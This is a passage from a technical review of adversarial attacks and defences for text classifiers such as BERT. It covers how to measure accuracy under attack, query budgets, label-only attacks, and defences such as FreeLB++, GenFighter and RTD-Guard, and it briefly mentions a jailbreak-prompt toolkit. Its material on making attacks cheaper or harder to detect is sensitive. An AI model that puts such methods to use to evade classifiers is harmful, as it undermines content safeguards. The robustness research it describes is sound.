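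*S-GBT* also describes its best result on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics, as a certified robust accuracy of 90.7%. The results section reports the same number as accuracy under the particle swarm attack, and the model's clean accuracy was 63.3%. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because a proof only counts for texts that the model classifies correctly.

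For attacks on the same model, clean accuracy is fixed, so attack success rate and accuracy under attack rank the attacks identically. Accuracy under attack is the safer measure for comparing defences, because it counts only the texts that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. Drawing a separate sample of correctly classified texts for each model also makes the comparison uneven, because the weaker model's sample leaves out the difficult texts it got wrong.

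### Sampling error

Accuracy under attack on a sample is an estimate of what the attack would do to the whole test set. For a proportion p measured on n random texts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 45%, the margin is about 3 points either way with 1,000 texts and about 7 points with 200.

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the two best defences on IMDB under TextFooler scored 45.3% (FreeLB++, which trains on shifted word vectors) and 39.5% (SAFER). The margin for a difference between two scores is larger than for either score alone, because both contain error:

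1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n )

| Texts per model | Margin on one score near 45% | Likely range of the 5.8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 1.5 to 10.1 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | −0.3 to 11.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | −3.9 to 15.5 points |

Li and colleagues used 1,000 texts, enough to distinguish the 5.8-point gap between the two defences from chance. If the defences were equally good, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. With 200 texts the same gap would be weak evidence of a difference, and it takes about 560 texts per model to distinguish it from chance. The two defences' separate intervals at 1,000 texts overlap slightly, from 42.2% to 42.5%, but such intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so the one to check is the interval for the gap itself.

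FreeLB++'s lead is less certain under the other two attacks. It was ahead by 2.9 points under TextBugger and 1.4 points under BERT-Attack, and chance could explain either difference.

If both models face the same texts, comparing them text by text usually gives a smaller margin of error. Which model is better depends only on the texts that one classifies correctly under attack and the other misclassifies. This comparison requires the outcome for each text, which a results table doesn't contain.

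Researchers customarily attack 1,000 texts, as *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) did on IMDB, but they may use fewer when an attack or defence is slow. Bouri and Saoud attacked 500 IMDB reviews with TextFooler, to match an earlier test. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts on AG News but only 200 on IMDB, because the attacks needed so many queries there. Their defence, which adds a layer that discards information irrelevant to the label, scored 52.2% on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 48.2% for the best existing defence. They describe this lead as a great margin, but it amounts to eight of the 200 reviews, and the margin of error on the difference is about ten points. Combined with FreeLB, an existing training method, their defence reached 64.3%,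 a lead that exceeds the margin of error even with 200 texts.

### Differences between training runs

Results on a sample of texts describe one trained model, but a claim about a defence covers every model trained the same way. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which researchers control with a number called a seed. Two models trained with different seeds may have nearly the same clean accuracy but differ in accuracy under attack.

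If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of one model's score becomes

√( p(1 − p) / n + τ² )

Testing on more texts shrinks the first term but not the second. Li and colleagues publish one score per defence and attack, with no spread between runs, so τ is unknown for the comparison of 45.3% with 39.5%. The 5.8-point gap remains significant at the 95% level only if τ is below about 1.4 points for both defences. If τ were 2 points, the margin of error on the gap would be 7 points, and the lead could be due to chance variation between seeds.

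Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained each model with three seeds and reported the average, which divides the seed variance by three. If they used the same 200 reviews in every run, averaging did not reduce the error from the choice of reviews. If they had used 200 different reviews in each run, 600 in all, the margin of error on their four-point lead would still be nearly 6 points. Their main results omit the spread between seeds, so readers can't estimate τ from them.

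Some defences are random when they run as well as when they train. The defence in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* alters its input at random, and its scores under seven attacks have ± figures of 1.2 to 2.5 points. A ± from repeated runs on the same texts would measure only that randomness and would not include sampling error.

### Averaging over attacks or taking the worst

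Researchers who run several attacks on a model have to decide how to combine the results. Imagine ten texts, all of which the model classifies correctly, and three attacks:

| Attack | Texts on which it succeeds | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Second | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Third | 7 | 90% |

The average accuracy is 70%, and the lowest for any one attack is 60%. But only texts 8, 9 and 10 survive all three attacks, so scoring each text by the worst attack gives 30%. The three results always come in this order:

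worst attack on each text ≤ lowest single attack ≤ average

Accuracy averaged over several attacks depends heavily on which attacks researchers include, and adding a weak one makes a model look more robust. Gupta and colleagues tested an undefended BERT on AG News against five attacks. Its accuracy was 18.2% under TextFooler and 84.8% under BAE, and the average over all five was 46.6%. Without BAE, the average would be 37.0%.

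Ranking defenses by average accuracy can also give a different order from ranking them by their lowest accuracy under any attack. On IMDB in Li and colleagues' benchmark, RanMASK averaged 25.3% over three attacks and FreeLB 24.7%. RanMASK's average was raised by its 36.0% under BERT-Attack. Its lowest score was 18.0%, under TextBugger, compared with 21.7% for FreeLB, so an attacker who can choose the method would have more success against RanMASK.

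Scoring each text by the worst attack on it comes closest to what an attacker can achieve, since someone whose first attack fails can try another. It also gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Published totals aren't enough to calculate this score, because they don't show how often the attacks succeed on the same texts. FreeLB++ had accuracies of 45.3%, 42.9% and 39.9% under the three attacks, so its text-by-text score is at most 39.9% and could in principle be zero.

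The stricter method has two drawbacks. It uses the combined queries of all the attacks, so its result applies to a larger query budget. It also counts the invalid examples from every attack against the classifier. If each attack sometimes fools the classifier by reversing a text's meaning, adding attacks adds more of these cases.

### A score for how much of the text survives

An ordinary success rate counts a single-letter change and a rewording that barely passes the similarity threshold equally. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that takes a different approach. Its tasks involve misinformation, such as recognising propaganda or heavily biased news. The researchers saw no easy way to choose a threshold that would guarantee that the label stayed valid, for example by limiting how many words can be swapped in a real news article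 before it stops being credible.

They therefore removed the threshold and made similarity part of the score. For an original text x and an altered text x′,

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

- Confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't.
- The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely one sentence matches another in meaning. For longer texts, the program pairs each sentence with its closest counterpart and averages the ratings.
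- The character score is 1 − d / L, where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text.

The overall score is the average over all attacked texts, with failed attacks counted as zero. A higher score means a more successful attack and a less robust classifier.

In one of the benchmark's examples, BERT-Attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" in a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left", and the classifier no longer labelled it as propaganda. The replacement takes six character edits in a 131-character sentence, so the character score is 1 − 6/131 = 0.95. If the BLEURT score for meaning were 0.80, a value invented for illustration, the example would score 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

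The next table gives some results for whole news articles, averaged over four classifiers. The SCPN attack paraphrases the entire text instead of replacing single words.

| Attack | Decisions changed | Semantic | Character | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SCPN | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| TextFooler | 77% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Particle swarm | 40% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
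| DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

SCPN changed the second-most decisions, but its score is zero because its paraphrases kept almost nothing of the articles. DeepWordBug changed fewer decisions than particle swarm but scores higher because misspelling a few words damages the meaning less.

The character score has little effect on the ranking of word-substitution attacks here. It lies between 0.96 and 0.99 for all of them, because replacing a few words hardly changes the length or spelling of a whole article. The semantic score accounts for most of the difference between attacks, so the ranking depends on how well BLEURT measures similarity in meaning. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* urges caution about the scores for rumours on Twitter, where the language is far from the text such models are suited to.

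Multiplying the parts also hides how an attack got its score. An attack that changes every decision but preserves only half the meaning scores about the same as one that changes half the decisions and preserves all the meaning. The first attack may have produced no valid adversarial examples, but BODEGA gives it partial credit for each text that a threshold would have rejected.

The denominator for attack success differs between BODEGA's untargeted and targeted tests. The untargeted tests count any changed decision, even if the classifier was wrong at first and the attack corrected it. The targeted tests include only non-credible texts that the classifier had recognised as such. The full attack sets contain about 400 texts per task, so the share of decisions changed has a margin of error of about five percentage points when it is near 50%.

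## Query counts: what is counted and what the number means

A review misclassified after 50 queries counts the same towards the success rate as one misclassified after 5,000. Researchers therefore also report the average query count, as a proxy for the money and time an attack on a real service would take and the risk that it would be discovered.

In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier, but tested only 20 IMDB reviews because queries were expensive. With up to 2,000 queries per review, their attack took an average of 5.7 minutes, and two rival attacks took 8.7 and 9.3. They also note that a service can deny access to anyone who sends too many requests in a short period. *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (2021) also proposed a query budget as a more realistic restriction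 on attackers.

The number of queries affects an attack's price, duration and risk of discovery differently. The price depends on the total number of queries, but the duration depends on how many of them must wait for an earlier answer. TextFooler can send all its word-deletion queries at once because none depends on the result of another. TextAttack passes texts to the model in batches of 32 by default, according to its *Goal Functions API Reference*. The risk of discovery depends partly on what the queries look like. To rank the words of a 215-word review, an attacker sends 215 copies of it, each with a different word missing, and an operator who compared incoming texts could easily notice the pattern.

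### Where a greedy attack spends its queries

On a text of L words, a greedy attack such as TextFooler makes

Q = 1 + L + k₁ + k₂ + … + kᵥ

queries. The first gets the prediction for the original text, and the next L measure the effect of deleting each word. The attack then visits v words before it stops, and kᵢ is the number of candidates it tries for the i-th of them. No k can exceed the candidate limit K, so Q is at most 1 + L + vK.

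The attack makes 216 queries on a 215-word review before the first substitution, and 44 on a 43-word news item. If it then visits ten words and tries 20 candidates for each, the search for replacements adds 200 queries in both cases. The total is 416 for the review, 70% more than the 244 for the news item.

Ranking the words takes the same number of queries whatever the defence, so including those queries makes the relative difference between defences look smaller on long texts. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, TextFooler averaged 488 queries per IMDB review against undefended BERT and 1,026 against FreeLB++, or 2.1 times as many. About 209 of the queries in each average were used to classify the original text and rank its words. Without them, the averages are 279 and 817, and the ratio is 2.9.

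PWWS has a higher fixed cost, since its ranking also takes up to K × L queries to test synonyms.

### Choices that change the count

Published averages for TextFooler differ widely even on the same dataset:

| Source | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 357 | 1,134 |
| Guo and colleagues | 255 | 733 |
| Mozes and colleagues, successful attacks only | | 515 |
| Li and colleagues | 317 | 488 |
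| Enhos and colleagues | | 107 |

Some of the spread in query counts comes from different victim models and attack budgets. For example, Li and colleagues' cap on changed words ends many attacks on IMDB early. Differences in how papers count queries can also change the number a lot, and may explain the figure of 107.

One choice is whether to include failed attacks. Li and colleagues average over every attack, while Wang and Lin define their count as the queries an attack makes "to achieve success". If R is the success rate, and successful and failed attacks take q₁ and q₂ queries on average, then the average over all attacks is

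R × q₁ + (1 − R) × q₂

Mozes and colleagues' genetic attack, for example, averaged 3,558 queries when it succeeded and 8,069 when it failed. At a success rate of 50%, the average over all attacks would be 5,814, or 63% more than the average over successes. Wang and Lin used TextAttack's default settings, so their figures may include failed attacks, even though the definition covers only successful ones.

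Repeated texts also make query counts differ, because TextAttack answers them from a cache of stored outputs, which holds up to 1,048,576 results by default. Genetic attacks often repeat a text, while greedy attacks seldom do. Morris and colleagues found that the cache made one genetic attack five times faster. If running the model took most of the time, about four in five of that attack's requests were repeats, so a count of distinct texts would be about a fifth of a count of all requests. The lower count is closer to the number of queries a real attacker would need to send, since anyone can store the answers.

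Caching can distort results for defences that alter their input at random, because the same text can get different probabilities each time it is classified. A cache returns the first result whenever the attack repeats a query, so the attack cannot average out the randomness, which favours the defence. But the attack stops and records a success as soon as one query returns a wrong label, even if the classifier would label that text correctly nine times out of ten. Researchers can check for this by turning off the cache and classifying each final text several times.

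Many of these random defences reduce the noise by averaging the classifier's outputs over several altered copies of a text. With independent copies, the noise falls with the square root of their number, to a quarter with 16 copies and a tenth with 100. Li and colleagues used 100 copies on AG News and 16 on IMDB, and evidently charged the attacker one query per answer. Ranking 44 words would otherwise have taken over 4,400 queries, far more than any average they report for AG News. The table gives their results under TextFooler, with the number of times the classifier itself had to run:

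| Dataset and defence | Accuracy under attack | Queries | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, none | 19.1% | 317 | 317 |
| AG News, SAFER | 31.8% | 350 | 35,010 |
| AG News, RanMASK | 37.9% | 583 | 58,340 |
| AG News, FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 419 | 419 |
| IMDB, none | 10.3% | 488 | 488 |
| IMDB, SAFER | 39.5% | 1,702 | 27,227 |
| IMDB, RanMASK | 22.0% | 1,493 | 23,894 |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 45.3% | 1,026 | 1,026 |

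When a service runs its model several times to produce one answer, an attack on it should still be counted as one query per answer, because the attacker sends one text and receives one result. The service's owner has to do the extra runs, and has to do them for ordinary texts too. An attacker who holds a copy of the model would have to do all the runs themselves.

### Whether more queries mean a stronger defence

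Li and colleagues and Wang and Lin both treat a higher query count as a sign of a more robust model. The average count can rise simply because more attacks fail, since a greedy attack stops as soon as it succeeds, while a failed one usually continues until it runs out of words, permitted changes or queries. If a success takes 300 queries and a failure 600 against each of two defences, attack success rates of 80% and 50% produce averages of 360 and 450. The second defence has the higher average only because more attacks on it failed, which the success rate already shows.

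Wang and Lin's results come close to this pattern. They ran TextFooler on short film-review texts against BGE-M3, a model about five times the size of BERT, with no defence and with each of eight defences. With no defence, the attack succeeded 92.9% of the time and averaged 91 queries. With TTSO++, a training method meant to curb overconfidence, it succeeded 49.0% of the time and averaged 164. If successful attacks took about 79 queries and failed ones about 245 in both cases, the averages would be exactly these. The same two figures predict the averages for the other seven defences to within 13 queries, and for five of them to within four. The query count in this test therefore provides little information beyond the success rate.

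TextBugger gave a different result on the same model and texts. It succeeded 46.1% of the time under the ALS defence, with an average of 46 queries, and 38.1% of the time under TTSO, a simpler version of TTSO++, with an average of 105. If every successful attack took one fixed number of queries and every failed attack another, and both numbers were the same under the two defences, the average under TTSO would be at most 53. TTSO must therefore have changed how the attacks proceeded as well as how often they failed, but the average does not show whether it made errors rarer or only harder to find.

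In Li and colleagues' results, more robust models tend to have higher query counts. Across the undefended model and the eleven defences under TextFooler, the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and queries is 0.83 on AG News and 0.59 on IMDB, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Ranking models by queries can still mislead. On AG News, TextFooler used 583 queries against RanMASK and 419 against FreeLB++, but accuracy under attack was 37.9% for RanMASK and 51.5% for FreeLB++, a difference of 136 texts in 1,000.

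Accuracy under attack and query counts do not always rise together. Two related defences tested on IMDB both train the classifier on adversarial examples, and one, MixADA, also trains on blends of texts. Both had 19.0% accuracy under TextFooler, but the attack averaged 837 queries against the defence without blends and 523 against MixADA. Under TextBugger on AG News, a defence called ASCC raised accuracy from 23.5% to 37.0%, while queries fell slightly, from 321 to 307.

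One reason is that an attack can fail after few queries or many, even though the classifier labels the text correctly in both cases. If nearly every word that TextFooler visits has a replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence a little, the attack soon uses up the 13 changes it may make to an average AG News item and fails after few queries. If most words have no such replacement, the attack tries all the candidates for each of those words, leaves the word unchanged and moves on, so it can fail after far more queries.

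A defence can also slow down attacks that eventually succeed. On AG News, RanMASK hides about 90% of the words in each of 100 copies of the text, so a replaced word appears in only about ten of them. Each replacement probably has a small effect on the average output, so the attack may need many replacements before the label changes.

Query counts are easier to interpret when researchers compare attacks on the same model. If two attacks succeed equally often under the same limits, the one that uses fewer queries is more efficient.

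### What the average leaves out

An attack needs a minimum number of queries to rank the words in a text, but a few texts can take many times more. For example, an attack on 100 news items protected by one defence might succeed on 80 of them after 120 queries each and give up on the other 20 after 1,500 each. The average is 396 queries, although most items took 120. A second defence that makes the attack take 396 queries on every item has the same average. But an attacker limited to 200 queries per item would succeed on 80 items under the first defence and none under the second.

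The tests by Guo and colleagues give a rare view of how widely real attacks vary. They ran TextFooler against BERT with three different query limits:

| Dataset | TextFooler's reported average | Success within three query limits |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 255 | 16% within 100, 36% within 200, 56% within 300 |
| IMDB | 733 | 40% within 400, 66% within 700, 75% within 1,000 |

On IMDB, attacks succeeded on two-fifths of the reviews within 400 queries, a little over half the reported average. Attacks that take many more queries raise the average. Text length explains some of this variation, since ranking the words in a 600-word review takes over 600 queries. A median would be less sensitive to such reviews.

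A wide spread also makes the average less precise. In the invented example, the standard deviation is 552 queries, so with 1,000 texts per model, the 95% margin of error would be about 34 queries for one average and 48 for the difference between two averages. Papers often report average query counts to one decimal place, which suggests far more precision than that.

### Budgets for label-only attacks

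An attacker who sees only labels starts with random changes, which often mangle the text badly, and uses further queries to repair it. Researchers therefore fix the number of queries in advance and compare the texts that the attacks find within that limit.

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) allowed 1,000 queries per text. Every attack began from the same random starting point, so all had the same success rate and were compared on similarity and the number of words changed. Against BERT on AG News, TextHoaxer changed 15.8% of the words, compared with 17.8% for the 2020 genetic attack. On IMDB, the figures were 5.2% and 5.6%. Both gaps are less than one word in a text of average length.

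Yu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries and counted an attack as successful only if it changed fewer than 25% of the words, so success rates could differ between attacks. On IMDB, their attack succeeded against BERT on 81.5% of reviews, compared with 78.8% for TextHoaxer and 77.0% for the 2020 genetic attack. Two attacks that had access to BERT's probabilities did worse. Particle swarm succeeded on 60.3% of reviews and an older genetic attack on 50.9%, because 2,000 queries is very few for a search that uses a population of texts.

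A fixed query limit allows more queries per word on short texts. A limit of 1,000 allows 23 queries per word on a 43-word news item but fewer than five per word on a 215-word review. In 2026, Guo and colleagues based their limits for LBA on TextFooler's average query count for each dataset, with one limit well below it, one slightly below and one above. They counted every query, including those used to produce the random starting text. The table shows the share of words that four label-only attacks changed against BERT under the lowest and highest limits. All four have the same success rate because they used the same starting method.

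| | AG News, 100 queries | AG News, 300 queries | IMDB, 400 queries | IMDB, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | 14.3% | 12.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| TextHoaxer | 25.4% | 17.7% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 33.7% | 14.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| 2020 genetic attack | 39.3% | 29.0% | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| Success rate of all four | 78.0% | 87.7% | 87.3% | 93.3% |

LBA changed the fewest words every time, but the ranking of the other attacks depends on the query limit. On AG News, TextHoaxer changed fewer words than HQA-Attack with 100 queries but more with 300. LBA's lead over the next-best attack on that dataset also shrank, from 11 percentage points with 100 queries to about two with 300.

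The label-only attacks also succeeded more often than TextFooler within the same query limits, even though TextFooler had access to probabilities. With 100 queries on AG News, TextFooler succeeded on only 16% of texts. It uses about 44 of those queries to classify the original text and rank its words, while a label-only attack's random start can change the label within a few queries. When TextFooler did succeed, it changed only 6.3% of the words, but those texts were probably the easiest to attack.

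Success rates from these tests are therefore weak evidence of a classifier's robustness unless researchers also cap the number of changed words or check the results with readers. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label IMDB reviews that had been altered with a limit of 700 queries, 50 from each attack. The volunteers gave the original label 90.6% of the time for LBA's texts and 64.4% of the time for the 2020 genetic attack's. With two possible labels, random guessing would score 50%.

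### Time and computation

An attacker can save queries by doing more work locally. LBA scores candidate texts with a sentence encoder, a grammar checker and the language model GPT-2, and uses the scores to discard many of them before querying the classifier. Yu and colleagues' attack makes the opposite trade-off by not using a sentence encoder during the search. In their Amazon test, it was faster than both attacks they compared it with under the same query limit, but on IMDB reviews its altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals.

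*AdversariaLLM* (2025) proposes recording several measures of effort together. It is a toolkit for attacks that search for prompts that make a large language model produce harmful output. For each attack, it logs the number of model runs, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations, which, unlike elapsed time, does not depend on the computer. Because the toolkit counts each model run as a query, it would record 100 queries for every answer an attack gets from RanMASK on AG News. The "queries" columns in two tables could therefore differ a hundredfold for the same attack.

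The toolkit also separates the cost of finding a harmful prompt from the cost of sampling the model's replies to it. A text classifier needs no such sampling, but a similar separation would help with attacks that prepare in advance, such as Enhos and colleagues' attack with its dictionary of word swaps. If preparation takes P queries and the attacker then attacks n texts at q queries each, the full cost per text is

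P / n + q

Suppose building the dictionary took 100,000 queries and each review then took 27 more. An attacker altering 1,000 reviews would average 127 queries per review, and one altering only ten would average 10,027.

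## What scores defences have reached

Some defences change how a classifier learns, and others change the text it receives or combine several of its predictions into one. Most defences tested on IMDB and AG News belong to one of seven families.

### How each family works

The most direct defence is to train on attacked texts. Researchers run an attack against the classifier, give each altered text the label of its original, and add it to the training set. Li and colleagues call this adversarial data augmentation. The defender has to pick an attack in advance, and even a large set of altered texts is a tiny fraction of those an attacker could produce. MixADA also adds blends of texts to the training set to cover more of these possibilities.

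Adversarial training in embedding space skips the search for words. A classifier turns every word into a vector, and this kind of training shifts the vectors directly, in whatever direction most increases the error. If X stands for the vectors of a text, y for its label, δ for the shift and θ for the model's parameters, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(X + δ), y) ]

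where ε caps the size of the shift. To find a damaging shift, the training program calculates the gradient g of the loss, takes a step of length α along it, and repeats:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖

If δ grows longer than ε, the program shrinks it back to that length. PGD (projected gradient descent) trains the model on the final shift, while FreeLB also trains it on the intermediate shifts. Neither method needs a list of synonyms. But a shifted vector seldom matches a real word, which may be why these methods help less against text attacks than their success with images would suggest.

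DNE and ASCC, both from 2021, train over synonym regions instead. They allow only those shifts that keep a word's vector among the vectors of its synonyms, which means any weighted average of them:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with no weight negative and all weights adding up to 1

During training, the defender then searches these regions for the points where the classifier does worst. These points are closer to real substitutions than PGD's are, but the defender has to guess which synonyms the attacker will use.

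SAFER and RanMASK are random smoothing methods, which combine a classifier's outputs for many altered copies of a text. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words.

Rewriting, or purification, is meant to remove the attacker's changes before classification. ATINTER, which Gupta and colleagues tested, rewrites the text with a language model. RMLM, from 2023, adds random noise to a text, corrects it, and then filters out texts that still look attacked.

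Regularisation changes the training objective without generating altered texts. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level. Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label, and TTSO curbs confidence by dividing the model's raw outputs by a high "temperature" during training. GBM and S-GBT, which penalise slope and curvature, are also regularisation methods.

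Detectors are meant to identify attacked texts without changing the classifier, so that the operator can reject those texts or have someone read them. A simple detector might use a language model to measure how improbable a text is. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms, on the assumption that attacks tend to introduce rare words, and measures how the classifier's confidence changes.

### The 2021 benchmark and FreeLB++

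Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT, all under the same attack budget. The table shows accuracy under two of their three attacks, with each figure measured on 1,000 texts.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
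| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

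Every defence helped, but few helped equally on both datasets. Data augmentation doubled accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, where only FreeLB++ did better. On IMDB it added nine points under TextFooler and less than two under BERT-Attack. A review can be reworded in far more ways than a news item, so the altered training texts probably cover a smaller share of the possible rewordings. SAFER was the strongest of the existing defences on IMDB but unremarkable on AG News. Training in embedding space was the only approach in the table that raised clean accuracy on both datasets.

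FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own modification of FreeLB. Under TextFooler, it raised accuracy from BERT's 19.1% to 51.5% on AG News and from 10.3% to 45.3% on IMDB. It makes two changes, and the first is to drop the cap ε on the size of the shift. Earlier work had usually set ε very low, for example at 0.01, because its purpose was to improve ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues varied the cap on AG News and measured accuracy under attack:

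| Largest permitted shift | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.5% | 43.6% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| 0.1 | 36.1% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 1 | 45.8% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| No cap | 45.8% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

The last two rows are identical because the shift never grows as long as 1. Each step adds at most α to its length, so after t steps

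‖δ‖ ≤ t × α

and the number of steps limits the search even without a cap. The second change in FreeLB++ is therefore to take more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, but accuracy under attack kept rising until 30 for FreeLB++ and until ten for PGD without a cap. Li and colleagues suggest that too few steps leave the model unprepared for strong attacks, while too many produce training examples that no longer resemble the originals.

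Much of FreeLB++'s lead over PGD in the main table comes from one setting, the cap. When the cap rose from 0.01 to 0.1, PGD's accuracy under TextFooler doubled, from 21.8% to 43.6%. Li and colleagues ran the older defences with settings from the original papers, and some of those defences might also have improved if retuned for robustness.

Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, nearly eight points below RanMASK and seventh among the eleven defences. Ordinary FreeLB scored 43.9%, but a gap that small could be due to chance. Dropping the cap did not help FreeLB under this attack, although it helped PGD, as the second column of the table on caps shows. On IMDB, FreeLB++ did better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack, scoring 39.9% compared with 21.7%.

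*Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022), a follow-up to FreeLB++, reports a similar conflict between attacks. A larger step size raised accuracy under TextFooler but lowered it under TextBugger and BAE, so tuning the step size on TextFooler alone would have made the model more vulnerable to the other two attacks.

### Paraphrasing before classification

Islam, Serra and Jajodia (2024) combined rewriting with an ensemble in *GenFighter*. They assume that successful attacks produce texts unlike the training data. They measure this by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to the classifier's internal vectors for the training texts. The mixture model describes those vectors as overlapping clusters and scores how well any new text fits them.

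A language model produces several paraphrases of each input text. The system keeps the versions that fit best and paraphrases those again if they still score below a threshold, up to a fixed number of rounds. The classifier then labels the remaining versions, and the system averages its confidences, giving more weight to the versions that fit better and none to the worst-fitting one.

Islam and colleagues ran their attacks through the OpenAttack library on 1,000 texts per dataset, and reran four older defences with published code and settings. The results for BERT were as follows:

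| Accuracy under attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.8% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| FreeLB++ | 58.2% | 61.9% | 22.1% | 34.0% |
| Flooding-X | 56.1% | 61.9% | 31.9% | 43.5% |
| RanMASK | 62.2% | 64.0% | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| RMLM | 77.1% | 41.8% | 44.0% | 23.1% |
| GenFighter | 77.5% | 66.6% | 61.8% | 44.0% |

GenFighter had the highest score in 15 of 18 comparisons across three datasets, three attacks and two models. All three exceptions were under BERT-Attack. On IMDB under TextFooler, it led the next-best defence by almost 14 points, far more than chance would explain. Its lead over RMLM on AG News was four texts in 1,000.

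BERT without any defence kept 46.7% on AG News in these tests but only 19.1% in the 2021 benchmark, so this version of TextFooler was a much weaker attack. The 26-point gap between GenFighter's score and FreeLB++'s 51.5% therefore doesn't show how much GenFighter improves on FreeLB++. FreeLB++ also did far worse on IMDB than its inventors had reported, 22.1% instead of 45.3%, although the undefended scores were similar. When Islam and colleagues applied FreeLB++ to RoBERTa on AG News, clean accuracy was 33.4%, not much better than guessing among four topics. The training had evidently failed, and they left FreeLB++ out of that comparison.

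An ablation, which tests a system with parts removed, suggests that paraphrasing adds less accuracy than choosing among the paraphrases. RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News under attack by TextFooler was 49.6% with no defence, 59.7% with the paraphraser added, and 79.7% with the complete system.

### Catching attacked texts

*RTD-Guard* takes its detector from ELECTRA, a language model that learned to spot words that another model had swapped into a sentence. Word-substitution attacks leave similar traces, so the detector needs no further training and no examples of attacks. It works in four steps:

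1. ELECTRA gives each word in the text a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program hides the five most suspicious words.
3. It queries the classifier on the text with and without those words.
4. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes by more than about 0.3, the program flags the text.

In one example, an attack made BERT classify a sports item as Sci/Tech with 63% confidence. With the suspicious words hidden, BERT classified it as Sports with 98% confidence. Hiding five such words in a text that hasn't been attacked usually changes the prediction much less, because they tend to be names and rare terms rather than the words BERT relies on to classify the text.

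The method differs in this respect from GradMask, an older detector that hides the words that most influence the prediction. In an attacked text, those may be the attacker's replacements, but in an ordinary review they are often words such as "superb". Hiding more of them soon changes the predictions for ordinary texts too, which causes false alarms.

The next table gives the share of attacked texts that each of five detectors caught, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts. The last column gives the time each detector took to process 2,444 texts on the same computer.

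| Detector | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, PWWS | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability under GPT-2 | 69.5% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 33.3% | 123 |
| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 78 |
| GradMask | 95.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% | 91.3% | 168 |
| WDR | 96.5% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 92.5% | 384 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 35 |

WDR is slow because it deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier every time. RTD-Guard needs only two queries, plus one pass through an ELECTRA model. That model has 335 million parameters, three times as many as the BERT classifier being protected. A version with 14 million parameters also worked, though less well. Against the stricter version of TextFooler on IMDB, RTD-Guard caught 96.3% of the adversarial texts, fewer than the 98.7% caught by RDE, a detector that needs access to the classifier's internal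 vectors.

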